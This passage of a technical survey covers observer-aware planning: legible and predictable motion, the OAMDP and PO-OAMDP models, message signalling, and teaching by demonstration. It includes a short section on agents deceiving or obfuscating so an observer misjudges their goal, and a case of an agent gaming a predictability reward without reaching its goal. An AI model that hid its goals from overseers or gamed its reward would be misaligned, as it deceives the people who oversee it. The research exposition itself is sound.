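Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five more people how they expected HERB to move. All five imagined different paths, for different reasons. One thought HERB's hand was so big it would knock over the other object, and another thought HERB could move only one joint at a time. The experiment is decent evidence that legibility and predictability differ, but it also shows how hard it is to know what people consider efficient for an unfamiliar body.

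### Putting the observer's belief in the reward

Moving a hand is only one kind of behaviour. Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, extend the idea to any MDP. Their *observer-aware Markov decision process* (OAMDP) is a tuple (S, A, T, γ, ι, Θ, B, R). The states, actions, transitions and discount factor are the same as in an MDP, and ι is the starting state. The other parts bring in the observer:

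- Θ is the set of types the observer considers, such as possible goals or abilities.
- B turns the history of states and actions into the observer's belief μ over these types.
- R(s, a, μ) is the reward, which can depend on this belief.

If the observer is Bayesian, B updates μ after each step:

μ′(θ) ∝ P̂(a, s′ | s, θ) × μ(θ)

P̂ is the observer's model of the agent, and this model may be wrong. Miura and Zilberstein usually take P̂ from the softmax model in Baker and colleagues' 2009 study.

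Different rewards produce different behaviour. For legibility, the reward can be the negative distance between μ and certainty about the true type. For explicability, it can be the negative of the observer's belief that the agent is random. If the reward combines the two, the agent still makes a detour in the maze example, but a smaller one. In another example, an agent has to stack blocks to spell "ARMS", while the observer thinks the word could also be "RAMS". The most efficient first move is the same for both words. The most legible plan first puts R on top of A, after which spelling "RAMS" would take more effort.

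In an OAMDP, unlike in an ordinary MDP, the reward can depend on how the agent reached its current state. Suppose both routes in the two-goal example meet again one square before G1. At that square, the observer's belief in G1 is 0.434 if the agent came straight and 0.850 if it veered, so the next reward depends on the route. Planning over state-belief pairs solves this, but the number of pairs can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

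Alpha vectors do not help in general, even if the reward is linear in μ. Suppose an agent heading for G1 veers. This raises the observer's belief in G1 from 0.1 to 0.39, from 0.5 to 0.85, or from 0.9 to 0.98, depending on where the belief starts. If the value of veering were linear in the starting belief, the middle result would be the average of the other two, which is 0.68. In a POMDP, the agent averages over percepts using its own belief, which cancels the division in Bayes' rule. Here the agent already knows its goal, so the division remains.

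Miura and Zilberstein prove that finding the best policy over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete when the observer is Bayesian and the reward does not need too much memory to compute. Solving a finite-horizon POMDP is also PSPACE-complete. The hardness proof uses the observer's belief as memory. Each type stands for a variable in a logical formula, and setting a variable to false makes the observer rule out the matching type. The agent earns its reward only if the final belief encodes values that make the formula true. The problem remains NP-hard even if the agent has to use a fixed action for each state and the world is deterministic.

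An I-POMDP could represent the same situations but is even harder to solve. The OAMDP is simpler because it assumes that the agent sees the state and knows how the observer reasons. It also assumes that the observer sees everything and takes no actions, so situations where the observer's view is blocked require a different model.

In Miura and Zilberstein's experiments, an exact search could not solve some maze and driving problems within an hour and 2 GB of memory. Sampling-based tree search improved on the ordinary policy in all but one problem, where the ordinary policy was already the most explicable. In one driving problem, a car shows most legibly that it has noticed a pedestrian by braking at once to a complete stop.

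### What to reveal, and to whom

A planner can score well on legibility and still tell people something they do not need to know. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth along a narrow hallway while a robot came the other way. The robot used five controllers in turn:

| What the robot's motion signals | Competence rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| Its destination | 4.62 |
| A passing side, chosen at random | 5.05 |
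| A passing side, adapted to the person | 5.66 |
| A passing side, adapted by another method | 5.75 |
| Nothing | 5.05 |

People also changed speed more abruptly when the robot signalled its destination than when it signalled a side. The destination was already obvious, since the robot always went to the other end, but people needed to know which way to step. The researchers tuned each controller separately, which may explain some of the differences. Still, signalling even a randomly chosen side led to smoother walking than signalling the destination, which suggests that the choice of Θ matters.

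A robot's actions can also reveal what it has inferred about a person's goal. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot helps a person carry out the person's own goal. The robot's motion reveals which goal it has inferred, and the amount of control it takes shows how confident it is.

Whether the agent should veer also depends on the observer's β. In the two-goal example, it should veer when λ is above 1.96 if the observer assumes β = 2, but only when λ is above 4.13 if the observer assumes β = 0.5. Goyal and colleagues model a distracted pedestrian as someone who draws weaker conclusions from the same motion, much like an observer with a low β. In a second study with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently improve.

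### Paying for legibility with an ordinary planner

Designers can limit how much efficiency an agent gives up for legibility by choosing λ, capping the total cost, or penalizing each extra step. In the two-goal example, a cap of 5 would allow the veer but nothing with a higher total cost. A cap can be easier to set than λ, because few people know what a unit of belief is worth to them.

Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, charge for cost in a method that works with ordinary PDDL planners:

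1. A planner generates up to 200 different plans that reach the true goal.
2. The program translates each plan into the observer's version of the task, which may leave out things the agent knows.
3. For each opening part of a plan, it estimates how likely the observer would think each goal is.
4. It averages how close these estimates are to certainty in the true goal, subtracts γ times the plan's cost, and picks the plan with the highest result. Here γ is a price on cost, not a discount factor.

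The third step divides the cost of the best plan for a goal by the cost of the best plan that also includes the observed actions. With equal priors, the probability of a goal is proportional to exp(ratio / τ), where a lower τ gives more confident inferences. In the two-goal example, the ratio after a veer is 4/5 = 0.80 for G1 and 4/7 = 0.57 for G2. The observer's belief in G1 is then 0.91 if τ = 0.1 but only 0.56 if τ = 1. After the agent goes straight, both ratios are 1 and the belief stays at 0.5. The softmax observer's belief fell to 0.434 in the same case because it also accounts for the cost of the action not taken.

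Persiani and Hellström tested the method on nine standard planning domains, with ten problems in each. The table shows how the chosen plan compared with the most efficient one when the simulated observer saw every action in full.

| Domain | Legibility, γ = 0 | Cost, γ = 0 | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Cost, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | × 3.08 | × 3.21 | × 1.43 | × 1.17 |
| Blocks | × 2.44 | × 6.24 | × 1.24 | × 2.54 |
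| Ferry | × 1.58 | × 1.30 | × 1.16 | × 1.08 |
| Grid | × 1.03 | × 1.35 | × 1.00 | × 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 |

Without a penalty for cost, some plans repeated pointless loops because each loop raised the score. A small penalty removed much of this waste, and in logistics it gave a good trade-off between score and cost. In intrusion detection, no generated plan improved on the lowest-cost one. With γ = 0.1, the method gained almost nothing in any domain, so γ needs tuning for each task. The method can also miss a legible plan that the planner did not generate. No people watched these plans, so the gains show only that the method raises its own score.

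Translating the plan is particularly useful when the observer's map is incomplete. In Persiani and Hellström's example, a rescue robot can detect obstacles that its commander's map does not show. The robot uses the commander's map to judge a plan's legibility and its own map to judge the plan's cost. Without the translation, the commander might mistake a detour round an obstacle for a move towards a different room.

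### Adding messages

An agent can sometimes reveal its goal more efficiently by telling the observer. In *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, Miura and Zilberstein (2024) let the agent choose both an action and a message at each step. Messages do not change the world, but they may have a cost. The observer assumes that the agent sends a true message with probability α, sends a false one with probability ε, and otherwise stays silent. If several messages are true, they share α.

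Their experiments used α = 0.4 and ε = 0.1. Suppose that in the two-goal example, the agent can also send "G1" or "G2" at a cost of 0.25. An agent heading for G1 then has these options:

| Action and message | Cost | Observer's belief in G1 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, silent | 4 | 0.434 |
| Straight, "G1" | 4.25 | 0.754 |
| Veer, silent | 5 | 0.850 |
| Veer, "G1" | 5.25 | 0.958 |

The agent should go straight in silence if λ is below 0.78, go straight and send the message if λ is between 0.78 and 4.91, and veer and send the message if λ is above 4.91. Veering in silence is never the best choice. These results depend on the observer trusting the message. If the observer thought true and false messages were equally likely, sending one would have no effect.

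An agent can also combine messages with movement to reveal its goal. One of Miura and Zilberstein's mazes has five possible goals with different colours and shapes. The agent's path makes two of them unlikely. The message "green" then makes a third unlikely, and the message "square" makes a fourth unlikely, which leaves the true goal.

Messages make planning harder because nine moves and five messages give 45 combinations at each step. Miura and Zilberstein have the tree search choose the message and the move separately, so it does not have to try a bad message with every move. This helped most in a problem where a robot sorts rubbish, and less in the mazes. Miura and Zilberstein have not yet tested the observer model on people.

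### When the observer draws the wrong conclusion

Too much exaggeration can make people doubt that the agent is heading for any of the expected goals. Dragan and Srinivasa tested this on the point robot with paths ranging from the minimum-cost path to one with a cost cap of 320. In 297 responses, legibility rose until the cap reached 40 and then stopped improving. Most people answered early, so the researchers learned little from this test about the middle of the path. They then showed 90 other people the first half of a path and asked where the robot was going. People were more confident and more often correct with a cap of 40 than with either extreme. With a cap of 320, they were more likely to think the robot was heading for neither goal.

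The random-agent hypothesis accounts for this. Suppose the agent in the two-goal example can also make a wide loop, which costs 8 if its goal is G1 and 12 if its goal is G2. In the last two columns, the random agent again has a prior of 0.1.

| Action | Belief in G1, two goals only | Belief in G1, random agent possible | Belief in a random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
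| Veer | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Wide loop | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

A planner that included only the two goals would rate the loop as the most legible action, but the loop is the least legible to an observer who can doubt that the agent has either goal.

Exaggerated motion can also suggest the wrong goal. If a hand is reaching for the middle of three objects in a row, bending away from one outer object moves it towards the other. Dragan and Srinivasa found that the most legible path to the middle object is the predictable one.

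The agent cannot avoid this mistake if it does not know about the other goal. Suppose the observer also considers G3, a goal to the left, for which veering has a cost of 4 and going straight has a cost of 7. With equal priors, the observer's belief in G1 is 0.42 if the agent goes straight and 0.21 if it veers, while the belief in G3 after the veer is 0.75. The agent has taken a less efficient path and misled the observer, but its own model puts the belief in G1 at 0.85. To catch this, designers can ask people what they think the agent is doing without giving them a list of goals, or include "something else" among the answers. If people become less sure of the true goal as the motion becomes more exaggerated, the planner's list of goals or its model of efficient motion is probably wrong.

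### Hiding a goal

An agent can hide its goal using the same calculation with a different reward. Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish deception, which lowers the observer's belief in the truth, from obfuscation, which makes the observer as uncertain as possible. An agent heading for G1 can hide its goal with no extra penalty by going straight, which leaves the observer's belief in G1 at 0.434. An agent heading for G2 would incur an extra penalty of 3 if it veered to make the observer believe in G1. Veering would be worthwhile only if the agent valued each unit of lost belief in G2 at more than about 7.2.

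Miura and Zilberstein include the task reward because an agent whose reward depended only on uncertainty could often do best by standing still. Some plans need to be clear to one person and obscure to another. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) adapts Dragan and colleagues' observer model to plan motion for several observers at once.

These calculations assume that the observer does not suspect the agent of choosing its actions to influence the observer's beliefs. If an agent heads towards Y to hide that it wants X, an observer who expects deception may infer that the agent wants X.

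## Revealing a goal to an observer who sees only part

A detour cannot reveal a goal if a parked van hides it. In the two-goal example, an agent heading for G1 can go straight, which leaves the observer's belief in G1 at 0.434, or pay 1 more to veer, which raises it to 0.850. Suppose the observer sees the first move with probability p, whichever move it is, and otherwise stays at 0.5. The expected belief in G1 is then

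- 0.434p + 0.5(1 − p) if the agent goes straight
- 0.850p + 0.5(1 − p) if it veers

The difference is 0.416p, so the agent should veer only when λ, the value it places on each unit of belief, is above about 2.40/p. At p = 0.5, the threshold is 4.81.

The observer stays at 0.5 here only because both moves are equally easy to miss. If one were easier to see, and the observer knew this, seeing nothing would be evidence for the other.

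| Chance of seeing a straight move | Chance of seeing a veer | Belief in G1 after seeing nothing | Veer when λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 4.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 3.99 |

In the last row, the observer misses nine veers out of ten, yet veering is worthwhile at a lower λ than in the second row. The observer would almost certainly have seen the agent if it had gone straight, so not seeing the agent suggests that it veered.

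A blocked view matters much less for a message that the observer is sure to hear. With the 0.25 message from Miura and Zilberstein's model and p = 0.5, going straight and sending "G1" is worthwhile once λ exceeds 0.81, compared with 0.78 in full view. Adding a veer to the message requires a λ of 9.83, up from 4.91 in full view.

### The observer's update

Lepers and colleagues extend the observer-aware MDP to this situation. In their *partially observable observer-aware MDP* (PO-OAMDP), the agent knows the full state of the world and everything the observer has perceived. The model keeps the states, actions, transitions and discount factor of an MDP and adds:

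- Ω, the observer's possible percepts, and O(s′, a, o), the probability that the observer gets percept o when action a has led to state s′.
- Ψ, the possible values of a target variable, which is whatever the agent wants the observer to know, and φ(s, a, s′), which gives its value at each step.
- B, which turns the observer's percepts so far into a belief μ over states.
- R, the agent's reward, which can depend on what the observer believes about the target.

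The target can be a goal, but it can also change at every step or describe the world. In one of Lepers and colleagues' examples, an agent wants to show an observer which office doors are unlocked. It takes a longer route, hidden from the observer, and comes out at a place it could have reached only through two particular doors. The observer learns that both doors are unlocked without seeing either.

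To derive the observer's update, start with the current belief μ(s). The observer expects the agent to take action a in state s with probability π̂(a | s), a softmax policy based on the reward the observer thinks the agent has. The world then moves to s′ with probability T(s, a, s′) and gives the observer percept o with probability O(s′, a, o). The product of these four numbers is the probability of one complete explanation of the percept. The observer knows neither the earlier state nor the action, so it adds up the explanations that end in s′:

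μ′(s′) ∝ Σ_a O(s′, a, o) Σ_s T(s, a, s′) π̂(a | s) μ(s)

Dividing by the total over all s′ gives the new belief. A POMDP agent knows which action it took, so its own update omits π̂ and the sum over actions.

The third row of the table above is a simple example of this. The percept is "nothing", and the unknown part of the state is the goal. For G1, the sum over the two moves is 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 0.685, and for G2 it is 0.9 × 0.953 + 0.1 × 0.047 = 0.862. With equal priors, the belief in G1 is 0.685 / (0.685 + 0.862), or 0.44.

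The observer computes its belief about the target from μ. For each value ψ, it adds up T(s, a, s′) π̂(a | s) μ(s) over all transitions for which φ(s, a, s′) = ψ.

This observer assumes that the agent is ignoring them. In *Un cadre pour la planification consciente d'un observateur sous observabilité partielle*, an earlier French version of the work, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2024) call this assumption realistic in many settings. They add that under the opposite assumption, the agent and the observer would each be trying to model the other, which would create a chicken-and-egg problem.

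### Rewards for three properties

Lepers and colleagues keep the OAMDP's rewards for legibility (minus the distance from certainty about the true goal) and explicability (minus the belief that the agent is random). For predictability, *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors* (2024) has the observer guess the next action or the next state, and the reward at each step is minus the probability that this guess is wrong. The measures of predictability in the previous section concern whole paths, which is awkward when actions have random results, because the agent cannot commit to one path. The observer guesses the most probable option and chooses at random if there is a tie. Suppose the observer gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.4 each and "down" 0.2. If the agent goes left, its reward is −0.5. If the probabilities had been 0.41 for left and 0.39 for right, going left would have given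 a reward of 0 and going right a reward of −1.

### Why alpha vectors fail

Alpha vectors work in a POMDP because the value of a plan is linear in the agent's belief. In a PO-OAMDP, the value is generally not linear in the observer's belief, for two reasons.

The first is the reward, which is not linear in the observer's belief. Suppose the true goal is the first of three. The beliefs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) are each at distance 0.707 from certainty in that goal, but the belief halfway between them, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), is at distance 0.612. If the reward were linear, the distance there would also be 0.707. The predictability reward is not even continuous, since it jumps when the observer's best guess changes.

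The second is the update. As in an OAMDP, the denominator in Bayes' rule does not cancel, because the agent computes each percept's probability from the true state, while the observer divides by a probability based on μ.

The two-goal example, with the first move in full view, shows the result. Let λ = 10 and let the agent choose the better move for each starting belief:

| Observer's starting belief in G1 | Value of going straight | Value of veering | Best value |
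|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.21 | −1.13 | −1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 0.9 | 4.74 | 4.81 | 4.81 |

A convex function with these values at 0.1 and 0.9 could be no higher than their average, 1.84, at 0.5. The maximum over any set of alpha vectors is convex, so no such set can produce this column. Lepers and colleagues add that the optimal value can also be discontinuous at some beliefs, as it can in an OAMDP.

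Some rewards that depend on beliefs are easier to handle. For example, a robot might be rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about its own location. For problems of this kind, Fehr, Buffet and colleagues show in *ρ-POMDPs have Lipschitz-Continuous ε-Optimal Value Functions* that nearly optimal values change at a limited rate as the belief changes. A solver can therefore use the value at one belief to bound the values at nearby beliefs.

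### HSVI with a bound for each point

As in an OAMDP, the agent can still plan over pairs of a true state and an observer's belief. The best value satisfies

V(s, μ) = max_a Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) Σ_o O(s′, a, o) [R + γV(s′, μ′)]

where μ′ is the observer's belief after percept o. This is an ordinary MDP except that it has infinitely many possible states, one for each pair (s, μ). Lepers and colleagues prove that the problem over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete under the same conditions as for an OAMDP, so in this sense a partial view makes planning no harder.

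They solve it with a version of HSVI that searches in the same way but stores its upper and lower bounds on the best value differently. Standard HSVI can improve its estimate at many beliefs with one alpha vector. The adapted version stores a separate pair of numbers for each (s, μ) it visits, and updating one pair does not directly change the bounds at neighbouring beliefs.

The starting bounds matter more as a result. A naive lower bound comes from assuming the worst reward at every step forever. With γ = 0.99, this is 100 times the worst reward, which is under −200 in the legibility mazes below. Lepers and colleagues separate the reward into a part for the task and a part for the observer's belief. They take a policy that reaches the goal and assume the worst belief reward only until the agent arrives. For a route of 14 steps, this raises the lower bound to about −20 or better. Their belief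 rewards are never positive, so the upper bound is the best value for the task alone.

*Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) takes another approach for observers with a full view. It divides the observer's belief into a regular grid and presents two algorithms, both with theoretical guarantees. One of them updates only the promising parts of the grid. A grid would be much harder to use with a partial view, because μ then covers positions as well as goals. With probabilities in steps of 0.1, three goals need 66 grid points, while 50 combinations of position and goal need about 63 billion.

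### What the agents did in the mazes

Lepers and colleagues tested the method in mazes where the observer can see only some squares. The observer knows where the agent starts, considers the possible goals equally likely, and can tell when the agent has arrived. The reward is −0.01 for each move and −1 for hitting a wall. The observer's model uses a high β of 100, but because the penalty per move is so small, a step backwards is still roughly 15% as likely as the best move.

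In the main legibility maze, three goals lie beyond a single visible row. An agent heading for the left goal avoids the middle of the row and appears at its left end. It then steps out of view and back several times, because both appearing there and disappearing from there raise the observer's belief in the left goal. In a smaller maze, where the goal is close to the visible row, the agent doesn't do this, since the observer will learn the goal in a step or two anyway.

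Another maze has two routes to the same goal, and the shorter one has fewer visible squares. When the observer always sees an agent on a visible square, the agent takes the shorter route. Lepers and colleagues find that it takes the longer, more visible route when the observer sees it on those squares only half the time. Having three visible squares on a route instead of one, for example, raises the chance of being seen at least once from 0.5 to 0.875.

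An explicable agent instead crosses the visible row at the middle, which fits all three goals and quickly makes "random" less plausible, but it does nothing more to show which goal it has.

The table compares the observer-aware agent with one that takes the most efficient route. The values are total discounted rewards, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. The approximate path lengths come from converting the reported movement penalties into steps.

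| Task | Observer-aware value | Efficient value | Observer-aware steps | Efficient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left goal | −3.59 | −4.12 | 16 | 14 |
| Legibility, middle goal | −3.10 | −3.56 | 20 | 12 |
| Legibility, seen half the time | −3.02 | −3.26 | 10 | 8 |
| Explicability | −1.05 | −1.51 | 14 | 14 |
| Action predictability | −1.61 | −3.41 | 14 | 14 |
| State predictability | −2.46 | −8.40 | 18 | 14 |

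Lepers and colleagues emphasise the larger gains over a softmax agent, which scores −6.76 in the first row, but that agent also loses reward by wandering. The gain over the efficient agent is modest in legibility and large in predictability. All these scores come from the observer model that the planner uses, and no people watched the agents. A person might well think that a robot stepping in and out of view was malfunctioning.

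When the agent was rewarded only for predictable actions, it found a corner where it could choose "down" forever. The observer thought the agent was in a different corridor, where "down" was the sensible move, and so predicted every action correctly. The agent got a perfect score but never reached its goal. Adding the small penalty for each move fixed this.

The mazes are also small, with two measuring 7 × 7 and 7 × 8 squares, walls included. HSVI stopped when its upper and lower bounds on the value at the start were within 0.001 of each other, or after an hour. It converged much faster on the predictability tasks than on the legibility and explicability tasks, probably because the predictability maze is mostly corridors and offers fewer routes. The improved initial bounds generally gave a smaller gap at any given time, especially on the harder tasks, although the naive bounds sometimes gave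 a smaller one.

### Choosing a plan by the evidence it leaves

*Controlled-observability planning* deals with the same kind of observer without probabilities. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe an observer who knows the agent's possible goals and how its actions work, but receives only a coarse percept for each action, and several actions can produce the same percept. The observer's belief is the set of states that could have produced the percepts so far. After each new percept, the observer finds every state that an action could reach from a state in the old set, and keeps those that match the percept.

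A plan is *j-legible* if it reaches the true goal and leaves at most j possible goals in the observer's final set. In one example, a port manager has to load a red crate onto a ship and take in new cargo. A supervisor knows the initial stock but can see only that something has been loaded or has arrived. Suppose the red crate is the only one there at the start. If the manager loads it before the new cargo arrives, the supervisor knows which crate is on the ship; otherwise, the loaded crate could be the red one or a new one. The two plans have the same cost and the same result for the port, and only the order of the percepts differs.

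The planner searches over the true state and a few of the other states the observer considers possible. If it finds no suitable plan, it adds more of these states and searches again. It always finds a plan if one exists. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) reports tests on three standard planning domains and a demonstration with a Fetch robot in a cooking task.

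The same method can make a plan clear to an observer who already knows the goal. A rescue robot might choose a medical kit two steps away over one four steps away, because fewer paths are consistent with the shorter step count. Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish this from predictability. The observer receives the percepts only after the plan has ended, so the method helps them reconstruct what happened but not anticipate it.

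Working with sets avoids the need to guess β, and a goal that the percepts rule out stays ruled out however irrational the agent is. But the observer cannot use evidence that only makes a goal less likely. In the two-goal example, this observer would learn nothing from a veer, since the agent could still reach either goal. Controlled observability therefore suits sensors and logs with known rules better than a person watching a robot move.

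### When the agent does not know what was seen

In controlled-observability planning, the agent can know the observer's percepts because each action and resulting state always produces the same percept. The PO-OAMDP has to assume that the agent knows them. This assumption is reasonable when visibility depends only on position, since the agent can work out where the observer's view is blocked. It is stronger in the maze where the observer sees the agent only half the time, because the agent needs some sign that the observer noticed it, such as eye contact.

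Suppose an agent waits on a visible square, and the observer has a 0.5 chance of noticing the agent at each step. If the agent knows when it has been noticed, it can leave immediately, which takes two steps on average. If it does not know, it has to wait five steps to be at least 95% sure that it has been noticed, even though half the time the observer notices it on the first step.

An agent that wrongly assumes the observer sees everything can also send signals that are not worthwhile. With λ = 3 in the two-goal example, this agent would veer, because 3 is above the threshold of 2.40. If the observer sees only half of its moves, veering raises the expected belief by 0.208. That increase is worth 0.62 to the agent, less than the 1 it loses by veering.

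Miura and Zilberstein's OAMDP is simpler than an I-POMDP partly because it assumes that the observer has a full view. Lepers and colleagues drop this assumption but keep planning manageable by letting the agent see the observer's percepts. If the agent couldn't see them, it would no longer know the observer's belief μ and would need a probability distribution over the beliefs the observer might hold. After ten steps at which the observer may or may not have noticed the agent, there could be 1,024 possible beliefs.

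This need not be as hard as solving a full I-POMDP. If the observer is still passive and reasons in a known way, the agent can use its own path to calculate how likely each possible μ is. But it can't respond to what the observer actually saw unless it can find out what that was. Glancing at the observer or waiting for a nod is then useful for the information it provides, as listening is in the tiger problem.

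## Teaching by demonstration

A parent showing a child how to tie a shoelace goes slowly, exaggerates the loops and repeats the hard part, which is an inefficient way to tie a shoe. A *literal observer*, who assumes that the agent is only pursuing its goal, would have to attribute the pauses to clumsiness, whereas a *pragmatic observer* can infer from them which steps matter, because it assumes that the agent may be acting to inform.

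Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, model both sides of such a lesson. They distinguish instrumental planning, which aims only to change the world, from *belief-directed planning*, which also considers what an action will lead someone to believe. The idea comes from the study of language. If a friend says "I ate some of the pizza", the listener infers that some is left, because a friend who had finished it would have said "all". That inference starts from the conventional meaning of the words. Actions have no such meaning, so Ho and colleagues start from what a literal observer would infer. Bohn and Frank (2025), in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, make the same connection starting from language.

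### From doing to showing

Let w stand for whatever the observer does not know, such as the agent's goal, the rewards or how the world works. Ho and colleagues use four models, each built on the one before.

The *instrumental agent* ignores the observer and makes softmax choices, where Q(s, a; w) is the value of action a in state s if w is true:

P_do(a | s, w) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a; w))

The *literal observer* applies Bayes' rule to that agent:

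μ′(w) ∝ P_do(a | s, w) × T(s, a, s′; w) × μ(w)

The factor T is there because the result of an action is also evidence when the observer is unsure how the world works.

The *belief-directed demonstrator* plans over the state and the literal observer's belief together:

Q_show(s, μ, a; w) = Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′; w) [R(s, a, s′; w) + λ(μ′(w) − μ(w)) + γ max_a′ Q_show(s′, μ′, a′; w)]

The demonstrator chooses actions by softmax, with P_show(a | s, μ, w) ∝ exp(β × Q_show(s, μ, a; w)). At each step, it receives a reward of λ times the increase in the observer's belief in the truth. Without discounting, these increases add up to the final belief minus the initial one, so only the final belief affects their total, whereas a legibility score also rewards reaching that belief early.

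The *pragmatic observer* applies Bayes' rule to the demonstrator:

μ_P′(w) ∝ P_show(a | s, μ, w) × T(s, a, s′; w) × μ_P(w)

This observer has to track both their own belief, μ_P, and the belief a literal observer would hold by now, μ. They need μ because the demonstrator is trying to change it.

The demonstrator's problem is a kind of observer-aware MDP, with the same technical difficulty: its value function need not be piecewise linear and convex in the observer's belief. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) point this out in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* and approximate the value function by dividing the space of beliefs into a grid.

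In the two-goal example, w is the goal. With β = 1, λ = 5 and equal priors, the models give:

| | Straight | Veer |
|---|---|---|
| Value when showing G1 | −4.33 | −3.25 |
| Value when showing G2 | −3.67 | −8.75 |
| Probability when showing G1 | 0.254 | 0.746 |
| Probability when showing G2 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| Literal observer's belief in G1 | 0.434 | 0.850 |
| Pragmatic observer's belief in G1 | 0.203 | 0.992 |

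The first entry is −4 + 5 × (0.434 − 0.5). The pragmatic observer's belief in G1 after a veer is 0.746 / (0.746 + 0.006), or 0.992. Going straight is only weak evidence for G2 to a literal observer, but it is stronger evidence to a pragmatic observer, who reasons that an agent trying to show G1 would probably have veered. This is the same inference as in the pizza example.

### Showing which tiles are safe

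Ho and colleagues tested the demonstrator model in their Experiment 1a. Fifty-eight people moved a circle across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points, which gives eight possible reward structures, and everyone played one round with each. All participants knew which colours were safe. Half of them (the Do group) only had to play. The other half (the Show group) also knew that a partner would watch their moves without seeing the points and then play on a different grid, and that the partner's points would count towards their own bonus. The partner's grid was different so that the partner could not just copy the route.

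People in the Show group stepped on more coloured tiles and on a more even mix of colours. If orange and blue are both safe, the quickest route might cross only orange tiles, which leaves the partner unsure about blue. A demonstrator can show that both are safe by stepping on tiles of each colour.

More varied routes could also come from more careless play. To test this, Ho and colleagues fitted the instrumental model and the belief-directed model to each person's moves. The instrumental model has its own settings for random mistakes, so it can allow for careless play. It is also a special case of the belief-directed model, so the belief-directed model has to improve the fit by more than its extra settings would by chance. The belief-directed model did so for the Show group (p < 10⁻³⁹) but not for the Do group (p = 0.15). The 2018 paper analysed each reward structure separately for the same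 participants, and rejected the instrumental model for seven of the eight structures in the Show group and one in the Do group.

In Experiment 1b, new participants each watched one of the 464 demonstrations and judged which colours were safe. Half of them read that the demonstrator was trying to show them which were safe. Show demonstrations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5, and the instruction multiplied them by 1.14. An observer who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right 82% of the time with the first and 77% with the second. The first effect is clear, but the second only just reached significance (p < 0.05) even with about 1,860 participants. Observers therefore benefited much more from how the demonstrator moved than from being told what the demonstrator intended. The instruction did raise observers' confidence by about 3.6 points on a 100-point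 scale, as much as the Show demonstrations did.

### Showing how something works

A demonstrator may want to teach how the world works as well as what is rewarding in it. In Experiment 2a, 80 people crossed grids with red tiles, which took away 10 points, and green "jumper" tiles, which could carry them over the next tile. Strong jumpers carried them two squares 75% of the time and one square otherwise, and weak jumpers had these probabilities reversed. All participants knew which kind they had. The Show group could also win or lose 50 points depending on whether a partner, after watching, could identify the kind.

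The simplest way to teach this is to jump often and let the partner count. Where the demonstrator jumps makes no difference to an observer who only counts, so there would be no reason to take extra risks. But an observer who does inverse planning also learns from the decision to jump. Suppose a jump over a red tile replaces a detour that costs 4 points. Ignoring smaller costs, the jump loses 2.5 points on average if the jumpers are strong and 7.5 if they are weak. With β = 1, an instrumental agent would jump with probability 0.82 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. If the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, the observer's belief that the jumpers are strong becomes:

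| Result of the jump | Observer who only counts results | Observer who also does inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
| Clears the red tile | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Lands on the red tile | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Even a failed jump is good evidence that the jumpers are strong, because hardly anyone would have tried it with weak ones. A demonstrator who expects the observer to reason this way should take more risky jumps. Ho and colleagues simulated such a demonstrator and another who expected the observer only to count. Both jumped more than an instrumental agent, but only the first took more risky jumps.

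People in the Show group jumped more often, by about 0.7 jumps per round, and the odds that a jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high as in the Do group. This is the best evidence in the study that demonstrators expect observers to interpret their intentions, but two other results complicate it. In the fitted models, the share of completely random moves was 0.18 in the Show group and 0.03 in the Do group. The belief-directed model also beat the instrumental model in the Do group this time, though by far less than in the Show group.

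In Experiment 2b, 320 people watched these demonstrations and judged whether the jumpers were strong. Show demonstrations again helped. The reported coefficient of 0.90 implies that these demonstrations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.46, slightly more than the 2.31 that Ho and colleagues give. Reading that the demonstrator was trying to teach made no difference (p = 0.90). Ho and colleagues suggest that this was because there were only two possible answers and the demonstrations left little room for interpretation to matter. That is plausible, but the evidence for pragmatic observers in their own experiments then rests on the small effect in Experiment 1b.

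### What children learn from "watch this"

Ho and colleagues find stronger support in earlier experiments with children. In one by Butler and Markman (2012), an adult who was tidying up put a wooden block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. Depending on the condition, the adult did this apparently by accident, on purpose without engaging the child, or on purpose after saying "Look, watch this". Four-year-olds then got similar blocks that were not magnetic. They explored the blocks more, and tried harder to pick up paperclips with them, if the adult had said "watch this". Butler and Markman detected no difference between the other two conditions, and three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

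In the models' explanation, a literal observer knows that the adult is tidying up. Putting the block on the paperclips doesn't help with that, so it looks like a mistake whether or not the adult slipped. The observer still gets some evidence that the block is magnetic, because the paperclips stick to it. A pragmatic observer gets the same evidence and can also explain the action, since an adult who wanted to teach that the block is magnetic would do this.

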